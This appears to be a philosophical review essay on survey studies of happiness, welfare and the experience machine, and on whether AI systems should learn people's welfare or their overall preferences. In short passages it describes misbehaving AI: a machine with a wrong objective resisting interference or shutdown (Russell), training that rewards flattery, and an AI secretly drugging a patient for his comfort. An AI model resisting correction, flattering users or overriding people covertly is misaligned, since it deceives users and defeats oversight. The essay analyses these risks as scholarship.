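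Löhr's results give little support to the idea that philosophers resist such features. Buscicchi reports that among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored the scenario's assumptions or added to them. Geist reports that a significant minority of the philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions, and that the philosophers' justifications were inconsistent about as often as the laypeople's.

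Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable. If a philosopher refuses to enter for her family's sake but advises a stranger to enter, she contradicts herself only if both answers are about welfare.

More than half of the philosophers who chose reality showed no sign of misreading the scenario, so Löhr's figures do not justify ignoring all refusals. The figures also measure only whether people accept the scenario, and someone could accept every detail of it and still let moral views affect their judgement about welfare.

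### Whether a cruel nurse can be happy

In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether moral views affect judgements of happiness. In one story, a nurse called Sarah works at a children's hospital. She feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives the sick children vitamins, and in the other she poisons them. Participants rated their agreement with "Sarah is happy" from 1 to 7. Other participants read stories about a janitor or an uncle.

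The researchers counted only participants who agreed that the character felt good, rarely had negative emotions and was satisfied with life. Psychologists usually define happiness by these three conditions, so by that definition the good and bad characters were equally happy. But people who read one story rated the good characters' happiness at 6.34 on average and the bad characters' at 5.44. The averages were 6.48 and 5.63 among people who read both versions and could see that only the character's conduct differed. About half of the 593 participants came from academic mailing lists, and even experts on happiness showed the same pattern.

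Two experiments suggest that people don't rate bad people as less happy just because they dislike saying anything nice about them. In the first, Phillips and colleagues showed some participants a short lecture on research linking happiness to selfishness, discrimination and poor health. These participants then valued happiness less, but bad conduct still lowered their ratings, and the effect was not significantly different from that among people who had watched a favourable lecture. In the other experiment, participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier (5.74) than a shallow liar who used other people to get ahead (5.23). If dislike explained the ratings, we would expect the white supremacist to be rated as less happy.

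The wording of the statement made a large difference. When participants rated "is happy", good characters averaged 6.59 and bad ones 5.87. When they rated "feels good", the averages were 6.60 and 6.57. So participants could report a bad character's feelings without lowering the rating for immorality, but they took "happy" to mean something more than feeling good, or at least something different.

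The last experiment compared immorality with ordinary misfortune, such as being very poor or having a terrible job. When participants knew nothing about how the characters felt, misfortune lowered the happiness rating by 3.19 points and immorality lowered it by 2.45. When the story said that the characters felt good and were satisfied, misfortune lowered the rating by only 0.29 points, which could be chance, but immorality still lowered it by 1.36. Participants had apparently treated misfortune only as evidence of how the characters felt. Because immorality still mattered, Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral goodness is part of what people ordinarily mean by "happy".

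### Immorality as a sign of a troubled mind

In their draft reply *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reexamined the answers of people who had read both versions of a story. Of these people, 67% had rated the good and bad characters equally happy, so the whole difference between the averages came from a minority.

The share giving equal ratings also varied between stories. About 80% rated the poisoner as happy as the kind nurse. Only about 60% rated the janitor who stole from students to buy alcohol as happy as his generous counterpart, and 50% gave equal ratings to the two versions of the uncle, who in the bad version sexually abused his niece. If moral disapproval explained the lower ratings, it should have lowered them for the nurse who killed children more often than for the thief. Participants' explanations suggest another reason. One wrote that the uncle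 "is a very sick person and can't really be happy", and others thought the janitor's drinking showed that he was unhappy.

Kneer and Haybron infer that these participants used "happy" to describe a state of mind but did not fully believe the story's description of it. The written explanations in the original study support this inference. About 48% of them mentioned a difference in what the characters felt or experienced, and about 22% said that morality was directly relevant to happiness.

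The ratings for "feels good" are harder to reconcile with this account, since participants thought the bad characters felt just as good. Kneer and Haybron answer that people may imagine hidden distress beneath someone's pleasant feelings. This fits a comment from one of the experts, who thought the uncle was "battling some inner demons" and deceiving himself.

Their own experiment used wrongdoing that the wrongdoer's society approves of, which makes it easier to live with. Some participants compared Simon, who owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s where slaves live in harsh conditions, with Bernard, a doctor in the same region. Both men are wealthy, cheerful and untroubled, and sleep well. Other participants compared a warrior who tortures his tribe's enemies with a trader who shows them mercy. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters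 equally happy. When asked directly what they meant by "happy", about four in five also said they meant only that a person had a positive state of mind.

In their descriptions, Simon takes "great pleasure in everyday activities", while Bernard takes "pleasure in many everyday activities". This slight advantage for Simon could have hidden some of the effect of morality. Participants could also say on the same screen that Simon was not a morally good person, so they may have felt less need to condemn him by denying that he is happy.

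Still, most people in both sets of data kept morality out of their judgements of happiness. Between a fifth and a third did not, whether because they have a moral concept of happiness or because they doubted the story. That is enough to matter in a close result like Weijers's 55% majority for the machine. If a fifth of his participants answered some question other than the one about Boris's welfare, the share who thought the machine was better for Boris could have been a minority or a large majority.

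### Happy, doing well and leading a good life

Judging that someone is happy differs from judging that her life is good for her. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, which continues this line of research, reports a study in which 283 people read about the slave owner, the warrior, or a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Each was paired with a morally better character, and participants rated both characters on four statements.

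| Statement | Effect of bad conduct on the rating |
|---|---|
| "Is a morally good person" | 2.03 |
| "Is happy" | 0.36 |
| "Is doing well" | 0.43 |
| "Leads a good life" | 1.02 |

The figures are values of Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. Only about a quarter of participants let morality affect their ratings of "happy" or "doing well", but a large majority thought the morally bad character had a less good life. The bad characters' average for "leads a good life" was near the middle of the scale, so participants were not merely repeating their moral verdict. People ordinarily seem to count both morality and welfare when they judge whether someone has a good life.

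This matters for the experience machine because Nozick asked in 1989 whether plugging in would be the very best life. A reader who understands "best life" as these participants understood "good life" will include moral values in her answer without misreading the question. Weijers's question about the best thing for Boris to do for himself is less likely to bring in moral values, although "the best thing to do" can still sound like a request for moral advice.

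"Doing well" is also an imperfect substitute for "welfare" because people often say that someone with plenty of money is doing well. Simon is wealthy, so some participants may have agreed with the statement without forming any view about how good his life was for him.

Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, doubted that laypeople would understand a question about "welfare", so they described a gifted painter called Richard and asked "How well did Richard's life go for him?", on a scale from 1 to 7. Some versions changed how happy he was, others whether he had wanted to be a painter, and others how much he achieved. Happiness, satisfied preferences and achievement all affected the ratings, but happiness was especially important, even in a second experiment that set it against the other two.

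The weight people give to happiness in such a study depends on what the stories compare it with. The unhappy Richard is sad throughout his life, which is very bad, while the Richard whose preferences go unsatisfied wanted to be an athlete but became a famous painter. The unhappy Richard also feels that he never lived up to his promise, so the story changes his view of his achievements as well as his mood.

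The effect of achievement is the most relevant to the dispute about Molly and Polly. Participants thought Richard's life went better for him when he achieved more, although the researchers tried to keep his happiness and desires the same across the stories. An objective-list theorist can say participants recognised that achievement is good for a person. Silverstein, who thinks judgements of welfare and of what is admirable are closely tied, could say that they admired Richard and let this affect their answers. The researchers used the words "for him" to ask about welfare, but the ratings do not show which explanation is right.

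The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes a survey by Haybron about a deceived man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. Participants said that he was happy but did not have well-being.

*Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reported later experiments with a less stark result. As Bronsteen and colleagues describe them, participants rated a cheerful, satisfied man before and after learning that his family and friends secretly despised him. How the man felt influenced every rating far more than the facts he did not know. But those facts affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy", which they did not affect at all for about two thirds of participants.

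These results offer some support to critics of hedonism, since many people think a deceived man can be happy and still be missing something. They also fit Rowland's view that pleasure counts for more than reality. But judgements of "enviable" and "good" may reflect values besides welfare, so the clearest evidence is the change in judgements of "doing well".

### Asking the same people two questions

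*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* could separate these ideas because the same people rated the same characters on every statement. Economists and psychologists have done something similar with choices.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) described pairs of options, such as a well-paid job that leaves little time for sleep and a less well-paid job with reasonable hours. They asked people which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched, but some people chose an option they expected to make them less happy. Their expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain these choices.

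This is evidence that real people knowingly choose against their own happiness. But it does not follow that they choose against their own good. A woman who takes a stressful job because it gives her a sense of purpose may think that having a purpose is good for her. Concern for her family's happiness is more likely to be a non-prudential reason. To learn whether people are choosing against their own good, researchers would have to add a third question, about which option would be better for the person choosing.

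Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people about self-driving cars that might have to either sacrifice their passengers or kill a larger number of pedestrians. Participants generally thought it more moral for a car to save the larger number, and wanted other people to buy such cars. But they preferred their own car to protect its passengers.

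A manufacturer that asked people only which car was more moral would probably mispredict its sales. If it asked only which car they would buy, it might conclude that they saw nothing wrong with running over pedestrians. The answers to both questions together show that people feel a conflict between morality and their own safety. But the preference for a protective car need not be purely prudential, since a father may want one to protect his children.

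Asking the same people both questions also shows exactly how many would refuse the machine while thinking it best for themselves to enter, and researchers can then ask those people why. In Weijers's surveys, 84% of one group refused Nozick's machine, and 42% of another said that entering a machine was the best thing to do for themselves. These shares add up to 126%, so if the groups and scenarios had been alike, at least 26% of people, and at most 42%, would have given both answers. The surveys cannot narrow this range, because each person answered only one of the questions.

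The method has a weakness if moral views affect the answer about welfare too. Let $W$ be the lead that welfare gives to real life over the machine, and $N$ the lead that non-prudential reasons give it. If a share $c$ of those other reasons leaks into a person's answer about welfare, then

$$\text{choice}=W+N,\qquad \text{welfare answer}=W+cN,\qquad \text{difference}=(1-c)N.$$

Suppose someone thinks the machine would be slightly better for her, so $W$ is −1, but has a strong sense of duty, so $N$ is 2. Her total for real life is 1, so she refuses the machine. If nothing leaks, her welfare answer is −1, and she says the machine would be better for her. If three quarters of her sense of duty leaks, her welfare answer becomes 0.5, and she says reality would be better for her. Because her two answers now agree, a researcher might wrongly conclude that she refused out of self-interest. Agreement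 between the answers is therefore only weak evidence that someone has no non-prudential reasons, although a difference is good evidence that they have some.

People may also adjust one answer in light of the other. Some will make their answers match because they want to look consistent, while others will make them differ because they assume the two questions call for different answers. Researchers can check for this by varying the order of the questions and giving some participants only one of them.

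### Whether moral judgements belong in the answer

Saying that moral views "leak" into judgements about happiness or welfare assumes that they don't belong there, and some philosophers disagree. Phillips and colleagues mention Philippa Foot's example of a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoys his work in a death camp. Foot thinks he can't be happy, whatever he feels, because happiness requires a life that really is good. If Foot is right, people who give the cruel nurse a low rating may understand happiness better than the psychologists do.

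Phillips and colleagues suggest that "happy" works like "scientist". People will call a physics professor a scientist because she runs experiments and develops theories, but if she doesn't care about the truth, they also tend to say that in a deeper sense she isn't one. Similarly, the nurse may meet the psychological conditions for happiness and still fall short of what people think true happiness requires.

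Kneer and Haybron doubt that this helps philosophers such as Plato and Aristotle, who held that a vicious person cannot flourish. In the first experiment by Phillips and colleagues, participants considered the bad characters happy, rating them about 5.5 out of 7 on average, only a little lower than the good ones. Kneer and Haybron also question the use of a concept that combines feelings with virtue. If Anna is happier than Maria in this sense, we don't know whether she feels better or behaves better.

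The size of the effect is a problem for Plato, but not for an objective-list theorist who treats virtue as one good among several. On her view, vice makes a life somewhat worse for the person living it, but a cruel person might still be well off overall. Kneer and Haybron say that philosophers seldom defend this view.

Researchers could use surveys to learn whether participants think virtue is good for the virtuous, though not whether it actually is. They could ask participants who gave the nurse a low rating to imagine a friend who cares only about the nurse's own good. The question would be whether this friend should wish the nurse were kinder, even if being kinder made her no happier. Participants who say yes think cruelty is bad for the nurse herself. If they say no, their low rating probably expressed disapproval, or a suspicion that she was less happy than described.

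## Whether an AI should learn welfare or the whole of what people prefer

Suppose a woman thinks life in the experience machine would be better for her, but refuses to enter because she would despise such a life. An AI system meant to give people what they prefer would leave her outside, while one meant to maximise her welfare would try to get her in. Developers who knew both her judgement and her refusal would still have to decide which one the system should act on. Separating prudential from non-prudential reasons is useful only if an AI should treat them differently, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

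### Serving everything a person cares about

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI should serve the whole of what people prefer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should have satisfying human preferences as its only objective, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He calls these preferences "all-encompassing" because they cover anything a person might care about, however far in the future. They include a mother's sense of duty to her son and a man's wish that a rainforest survive after his death.

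In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues against the traditional practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and leaving it to find the means. People can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective would try to stop anyone from interfering with it. His example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable. The same argument applies to welfare, because a developer who wrote a theory of well-being into a machine would be giving it a fixed objective. If the theory were hedonism, and hedonism is false, the machine would efficiently pursue the wrong objective.

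Russell's alternative is an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. In the basic version, the person knows what she wants, and the robot has to help her get it without knowing what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches her. It has no incentive to prevent her from switching it off, because her trying to is evidence that it has misunderstood her. If she refused the experience machine, the robot would leave her in reality, whether she refused out of duty or because she thought reality was better for her.

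This becomes harder when a robot's actions affect several people. Russell lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the unsolved problems. In talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he suggests giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person, which limits the weight such beliefs can have. So even Russell's approach requires some knowledge of people's reasons.

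Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell as someone who treats preferences about a person's own good as the target for AI. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, which explicitly includes everything else a person cares about.

### Preferences about other people's lives

An AI that serves many people has to combine their preferences somehow, and a common proposal is to add them up. The economist John Harsanyi supported this with a theorem in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it assumes that everyone's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk. It also assumes that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's score for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores:

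$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't specify which preferences should go into the individual scores. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to include personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets themselves, but exclude external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. BLTC Research illustrates his argument with two people who both want to be rich. A fair calculation includes both wishes. If it also includes the first person's wish that the second be poor, it counts the first person twice, although everyone is supposed to count once.

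External preferences can be hard to spot. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin discusses Sweatt, a black man whom the University of Texas law school rejected under a whites-only rule. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee that expects alumni to give much less money if the school admits a black student. The committee could then defend segregation as good for the community as a whole. The alumni's prejudice would enter the calculation as a financial loss, so a filter that removed only openly hostile preferences would miss it.

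Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. Adding up everyone's satisfaction might favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied to such examples by arguing that real people's hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be very intense, because the total will favour the majority if the majority is large enough.

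Harsanyi, a utilitarian, at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, from the total for society. He thought that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. He later said, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), that all external preferences should be left out.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He pointed out, in a passage that Chang quotes, that information about why people want something is still information about their utilities, so a calculation based on people's preferences can include their reasons.

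### Two neighbours who disapprove

This example uses invented figures to show the difference an external preference can make. Clara wants to enter an experience machine, and nobody depends on her. Her neighbours Alan and Beth would never notice her absence, but they think nobody should live in a machine. Each figure measures how strongly one person prefers "Clara enters" to "Clara stays out", on a scale we assume is the same for all three.

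| Person | Own welfare | Disapproval | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Alan | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Beth | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | +5 | −6 | −1 |

An AI that added up the overall preferences would keep Clara out. If it also took these preferences to measure welfare, it would conclude that the three of them would together be worse off by 1 if she entered. In fact, Clara would be better off by 5 and nobody would be worse off. Even if each objector's disapproval were only −0.01, 501 objectors would be enough to outweigh Clara's gain.

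Training on many people's comparisons may not record how strongly they feel at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points according to their rank. With only two options, this is a majority vote. If Clara, Alan and Beth were the labellers, Clara would lose by two votes to one however much she wanted to enter.

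Kind preferences can distort the total too. Suppose the machine has one place left, which would be worth 5 to Clara and 6 to Dan. Two of Clara's friends would like her to have it, and their preferences add 1 each. The total is now 7 for Clara and 6 for Dan, so she gets the place because she is popular. Russell's filter for sadism, pride and envy would not change this result. It probably wouldn't remove Alan's and Beth's disapproval either, since they may sincerely want to protect Clara's dignity.

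Michael Winger, a lawyer who wrote to the magazine about Dworkin's essay, objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. This is only partly right, because a programme that feeds hungry people can be justified by what the food is worth to them, without counting the wishes of taxpayers who approve of it. The objection is stronger when the beneficiaries cannot express preferences. An AI that ignored what labellers wanted for animals or future generations would need another way to take those beneficiaries' interests into account.

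### Fairness and welfare need different filters

Alan and Beth are unaffected by Clara's choice, but other neighbours might be miserable about it. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, in which another person's situation affects one's own welfare, from commitment, in which someone acts on a principle even if doing so makes her worse off. If Alan lay awake worrying about Clara, his distress would count as part of his welfare, but his belief that living in a machine is wrong would not. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others, kind or malicious, when it does not affect one's own feelings.

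Filtering for welfare can still leave in a preference that Dworkin wants to exclude. Chang describes Sen's comparison of two ways to make a poor man better off at a rich man's expense. In the first, the government gives the poor man some of the rich man's wealth. In the second, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Sen stipulates that each man is as well off in the second case as in the first. The torturer's pleasure is part of his welfare, so a calculation based only on welfare has to count it, whereas Dworkin's rule would exclude his wish to see the rich man suffer.

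The woman who would despise life in the machine is the reverse case. Her reason for refusing is non-prudential, but her preference is about her own life, so it still counts under Dworkin's rule. He objects to external preferences because they make some people count for more than others. That cannot happen when a choice affects only the person making it, so his argument gives an AI no reason to disregard her sense of what is admirable.

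Using the woman's refusal as evidence of what is good for her is a different matter. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are evidence of welfare only when people choose for their own benefit and are good judges of it. She was not choosing for her own benefit. An AI could therefore respect her choice without inferring from it that other people would be worse off in the machine.

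### Following norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, with or without a filter. They point out that developers ask labellers whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so labellers are usually judging how good it is as a reply rather than reporting what they want for themselves. The labeller who prefers the advice to leave the job may only mean that it is better advice. On this view, AI systems already learn norms for a particular role, and developers misdescribe this as learning preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the norms should suit the system's role, and that everyone with a stake in them should help negotiate them.

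They illustrate the difference with an imaginary survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Adding up the answers is reasonable if the aim is to increase users' immediate welfare, but it leaves out what users would say if they also considered the law and the rights of writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A similar rule would settle Clara's case by giving the neighbours no say in whether she entered, so the AI would not need to find out how much of their disapproval was distress and how much was principle.

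The proposed standard for a general assistant is what a good human assistant would do. An AI that meets it recognises that some options may not be comparable, and helps a person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It might dissuade an angry person who wants to hurt someone, and refuse to do the harm itself. If someone asked whether to enter an experience machine, it would presumably explain what they would gain and lose and leave the decision to them.

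But people still have to decide what a good assistant does, and the reasons behind their judgements may be just as mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that if most labellers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. A labeller can also still answer out of habit when asked "Which is the better reply?" instead of "Which do you prefer?"

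Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to represent the reasons that a bare ranking leaves out. They argue that laundering preferences helps less than it seems to, because someone must decide what counts as full information or a distorted choice, and preferences alone cannot settle this. They recommend "thick models of value", which record what people care about in a structured form and connect it to their reasons.

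One method of this kind uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply, for example whether it is kind or supportive, because asking which advice they prefer would mostly reveal which side they are on. It keeps only the criteria that people value as more than a means to something else.

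Thick models are meant to separate values from fads, addictions and passing tastes. That would not by itself separate welfare from other values, since love and responsibility would both count as values, and a person may care about responsibility even when acting on it makes her worse off. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

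### What written principles leave open

AI companies also publish principles in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles and is then trained on the revisions. A company can state directly in such principles that a user's long-term interests matter as well as her immediate wishes, which it cannot do in a collection of comparisons.

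Edelman and colleagues doubt that text alone gives reliable guidance. In their example, a system is instructed to be helpful to users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving him the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining only the concepts might do some of both. The word "helpful" does not specify which kind of help the developers meant, so the system relies on patterns in its training data and may decide differently next time.

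The developers could settle this case by adding that learning matters more than passing, but they would be making a judgement about the student's good that he might not share. If the course were compulsory and he would never need it again, passing might well be in his long-term interest. A principle about long-term interests, like a welfare score, therefore leaves open whether those interests are what makes his life go well or what he would want on reflection.

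### Comfortable illusions

Training an AI only on cleaned judgements of welfare carries the opposite risk to double counting. In Weijers's survey, 55% of participants thought a far more enjoyable life in a machine was the best thing for Boris. A system trained on such answers might learn to treat a pleasant illusion as usually better for people than a less pleasant truth. That would give it a reason to tell a struggling novelist that his dull manuscript is brilliant. Training can already encourage such flattery, because raters sometimes reward it.

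Many people would object to being treated like this. Harsanyi says that we do not want to live in a "fool's paradise", even one that we could not tell from the real thing. We want real success and love, not the illusion of them. He adds that this attitude is in our interest, since people who rely on false beliefs make bad decisions. The novelist, for example, may give up his job to write. But false beliefs do no practical damage to someone in a perfect machine, so avoiding bad decisions can't be the whole reason for rejecting the illusion.

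Harsanyi holds that a person's interests depend on her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. He thinks it would be morally unacceptable to make someone live by our values instead of her own, and that we have no rational grounds for using our values to define her interests. He mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. An AI that equated welfare with comfort would have tried to persuade Freud to take the painkillers, or given them to him secretly.

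Someone who thinks an AI should maximise welfare can reply that this is only a mistake about what welfare is. If contact with reality is good for people, an accurate measure of welfare will include it, and the system won't lie to the novelist. But developers don't know which theory of well-being is correct. And an accurate measure would not help the woman who agrees that the machine would be better for her but refuses it for good reasons of her own, because a system that followed only her welfare would put her in it anyway.

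Harsanyi's view of paternalism suggests a more modest use for judgements of welfare. He thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but have no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. Similarly, an AI could use its estimate of someone's welfare when giving advice or deciding what to help with, without imposing that estimate on her. It could tell the woman that she would probably be happier in the machine, but that entering would conflict with what she admires. It would have to distinguish the two kinds of judgement to do this, even if it ultimately followed her overall preference.

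### Influences that people would disown

Overall preferences also pose a problem, because they reflect influences that people would rather be without. Stuart Armstrong, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, proposes that an AI should also learn what people think of the influences on their choices. He calls an influence unendorsed if the person doesn't want it to affect her, as when someone discovers that she is prejudiced and wishes she weren't. In his simple model, the AI starts from what a person's behaviour suggests she wants and corrects for bias. An influence counts as a bias only if she would regard it as one at some level.

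Armstrong's test would let people sort their own reasons for refusing the experience machine. A woman might ask the AI to disregard her status quo bias, but a father would not ask it to disregard his love for his daughter. The AI would also keep counting duty and admiration unless the person rejected them. The test therefore removes a bias without removing a person's morals, which is what someone who accepts Russell's target should want. It does not separate prudential reasons from non-prudential ones.

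It does not solve the problem of Clara's neighbours, who are proud of their disapproval. A bigot may also endorse his prejudice. An AI that serves several people would therefore still need a rule about external preferences or a norm that protects Clara's right to decide.

People's rules about their own choices can also be wrong in particular cases. Armstrong tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the alternative is blueberry. The waitress then says there is also cherry, and he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like this, and might endorse the rule that an option they don't take should make no difference. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, breaks this rule for a good reason. An AI would have to learn that she also endorses the exception.

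A more serious difficulty is that an AI could influence which reasons people endorse through its choice of questions. Someone asked "Are you just afraid of change?" may disown her refusal, but she may stand by it if asked "Would you leave your family for a pleasant dream?" Armstrong suggests using behaviour that the AI cannot have affected, such as what the person did over the past year. But behaviour reveals only some of what she endorses. The AI could try to fill the gaps by working out what she would have said if asked, but it would again have to choose the questions.

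In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that this kind of influence is unavoidable. They review evidence that people form preferences partly while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Making a choice can also change what people value, especially when their initial preference was weak. Someone who is nearly indifferent between reality and the machine might therefore become attached to whichever she picked first. Kanwal and Tran want developers to judge an AI by how it changes people's preferences over time, and to allow only changes that people would endorse on reflection.

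The timing of that endorsement matters a great deal. Armstrong notes that an addict may want to stay addicted, although he would never have wanted this if he had not become addicted. Likewise, a woman who has entered a machine and forgotten it will probably say she is content with her life. Her answer would be better evidence if researchers had asked her before she entered, using several wordings that the AI had not chosen.

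## What pairwise judgements can and cannot separate

An AI that uses a person's welfare when advising her and her overall preferences when deciding what to do has to learn both. A single pairwise judgement can't teach it the difference, because many reasons can lead to the same choice. A collection of judgements can do better if developers choose pairs in which the things people care about don't always occur together. No one seems to have trained an AI system on cleaned versions of the experience machine, so the case for doing so draws on the philosophers' surveys and on separate research into how reward models learn.

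### Four weights in one choice

Assume that four features of the choice matter to people: pleasure (P), contact with reality (R), duty to others (D) and keeping the present life (S). The simplest model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$u_{\text{real}}-u_{\text{machine}}=w_P\,\Delta_P+w_R\,\Delta_R+w_D\,\Delta_D+w_S\,\Delta_S.$$

Each $\Delta$ is how much more of that feature real life has than the machine, and each $w$ is how much people care about that feature. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the total into the probability of choosing reality.

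In Nozick's case the machine is more pleasant, so $\Delta_P$ is negative, say $-p$. Only real life has the other three features, so their $\Delta$s all equal 1, and the score difference is

$$(w_R+w_D+w_S)-w_P\,p.$$

Researchers could estimate $w_P$ and the sum in brackets by offering machines that are more or less pleasant, but they couldn't estimate the separate parts of the sum. Someone who gives reality a weight of 3 and no weight to duty or her present life will give the same answers as someone who gives duty the whole 3, or someone who gives each feature 1. Collecting more answers to Nozick's question wouldn't help, because each option has either all three features or none of them.

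### Varying the features independently

A factorial design solves this problem by including every combination of the features researchers want to vary. Each comparison in the table below is between a real life and a life in a machine, and three other features vary. When the real life is not the person's present life, she has spent half her life in each, like Boris. The invented weights are 2.0 for the machine's extra pleasure, 1.0 for reality, 0.8 for duty and 1.2 for the present life.

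| Machine more pleasant? | Does anyone outside depend on her? | Is real life her present life? | Score difference for reality | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | No | −0.2 | 45% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 | 55% |
| Yes | No | No | −1.0 | 27% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 95% |
| No | Yes | No | 1.8 | 86% |
| No | No | Yes | 2.2 | 90% |
| No | No | No | 1.0 | 73% |

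Researchers would see only the shares, but they could convert them to log-odds and work out the weights. The score difference averages 1.4 in the four rows where someone depends on her and 0.6 in the other four. The other features are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out, and the weight of duty is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The same method gives 1.2 for the present life and 2.0 for pleasure. In the last row only reality favours either life, so the weight of reality is 1.0.

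The top and bottom rows have the same share, 73%, for different reasons. In Nozick's case, the top row, duty and the present life exactly offset the machine's extra pleasure. Nobody could predict from that row alone what people would choose if no one depended on them.

Four well-chosen scenarios would be enough to estimate four weights, but using all eight lets researchers check whether the weights are additive. They may not be if, for example, a mother would refuse to leave her small child for any amount of pleasure. Pleasure would then seem to matter less in the scenarios where someone depends on her.

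*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on a study of how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted the features in each patient's favour. The paper's models therefore learn a rule for each feature, such as a threshold, and then combine the results with a formula like Bradley–Terry. A plain weighted sum is a special case of this approach. The models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones. Someone might similarly care whether a life is mostly real but not whether the last few hours a week are, and a plain weighted sum would misdescribe her.

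The weight of reality also includes reactions to anything else that always differs between the two lives, such as a dislike of tanks. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding illusions with other causes, such as the deception of Kagan's businessman.

Developers could apply the same method to a chatbot's replies. When a labeller prefers honest criticism of a novelist's manuscript to flattery, the honest reply is usually also the more useful one, since it may stop the novelist from quitting his job. Pairs in which the truth has no practical use would show how much labellers value honesty apart from its usefulness.

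The closest existing study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), asked a broadly representative sample of Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. It used their choices to estimate the value of features such as income and longevity. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The study did not include a feature for whether the life is an illusion, but one could be added, and a language model could perhaps be used to test many scenarios cheaply. However, a model that chooses as people do will presumably reproduce their mixture of prudential and non-prudential reasons. The study also asked which life people would prefer, not which would be better for them.

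### Turning the surveys into scores

The experience machine surveys did not use a factorial design, but their results can go into the same model. In Weijers's survey of Nozick's text, 16% chose the machine, giving log-odds of $\ln(0.16/0.84)=-1.66$. In his Boris scenario, 54.5% chose it, giving 0.18. Rewriting the scenario moved the score by 1.84 towards the machine (1.81 using the exact counts for Nozick's text, 13 of 79). The samples were small, and a 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 1.1 to 2.6.

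When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 people chose reality for Boris and 8 chose the machine. The log-odds of choosing reality are $\ln(73/8)=2.21$, with an interval from about 1.5 to 2.9.

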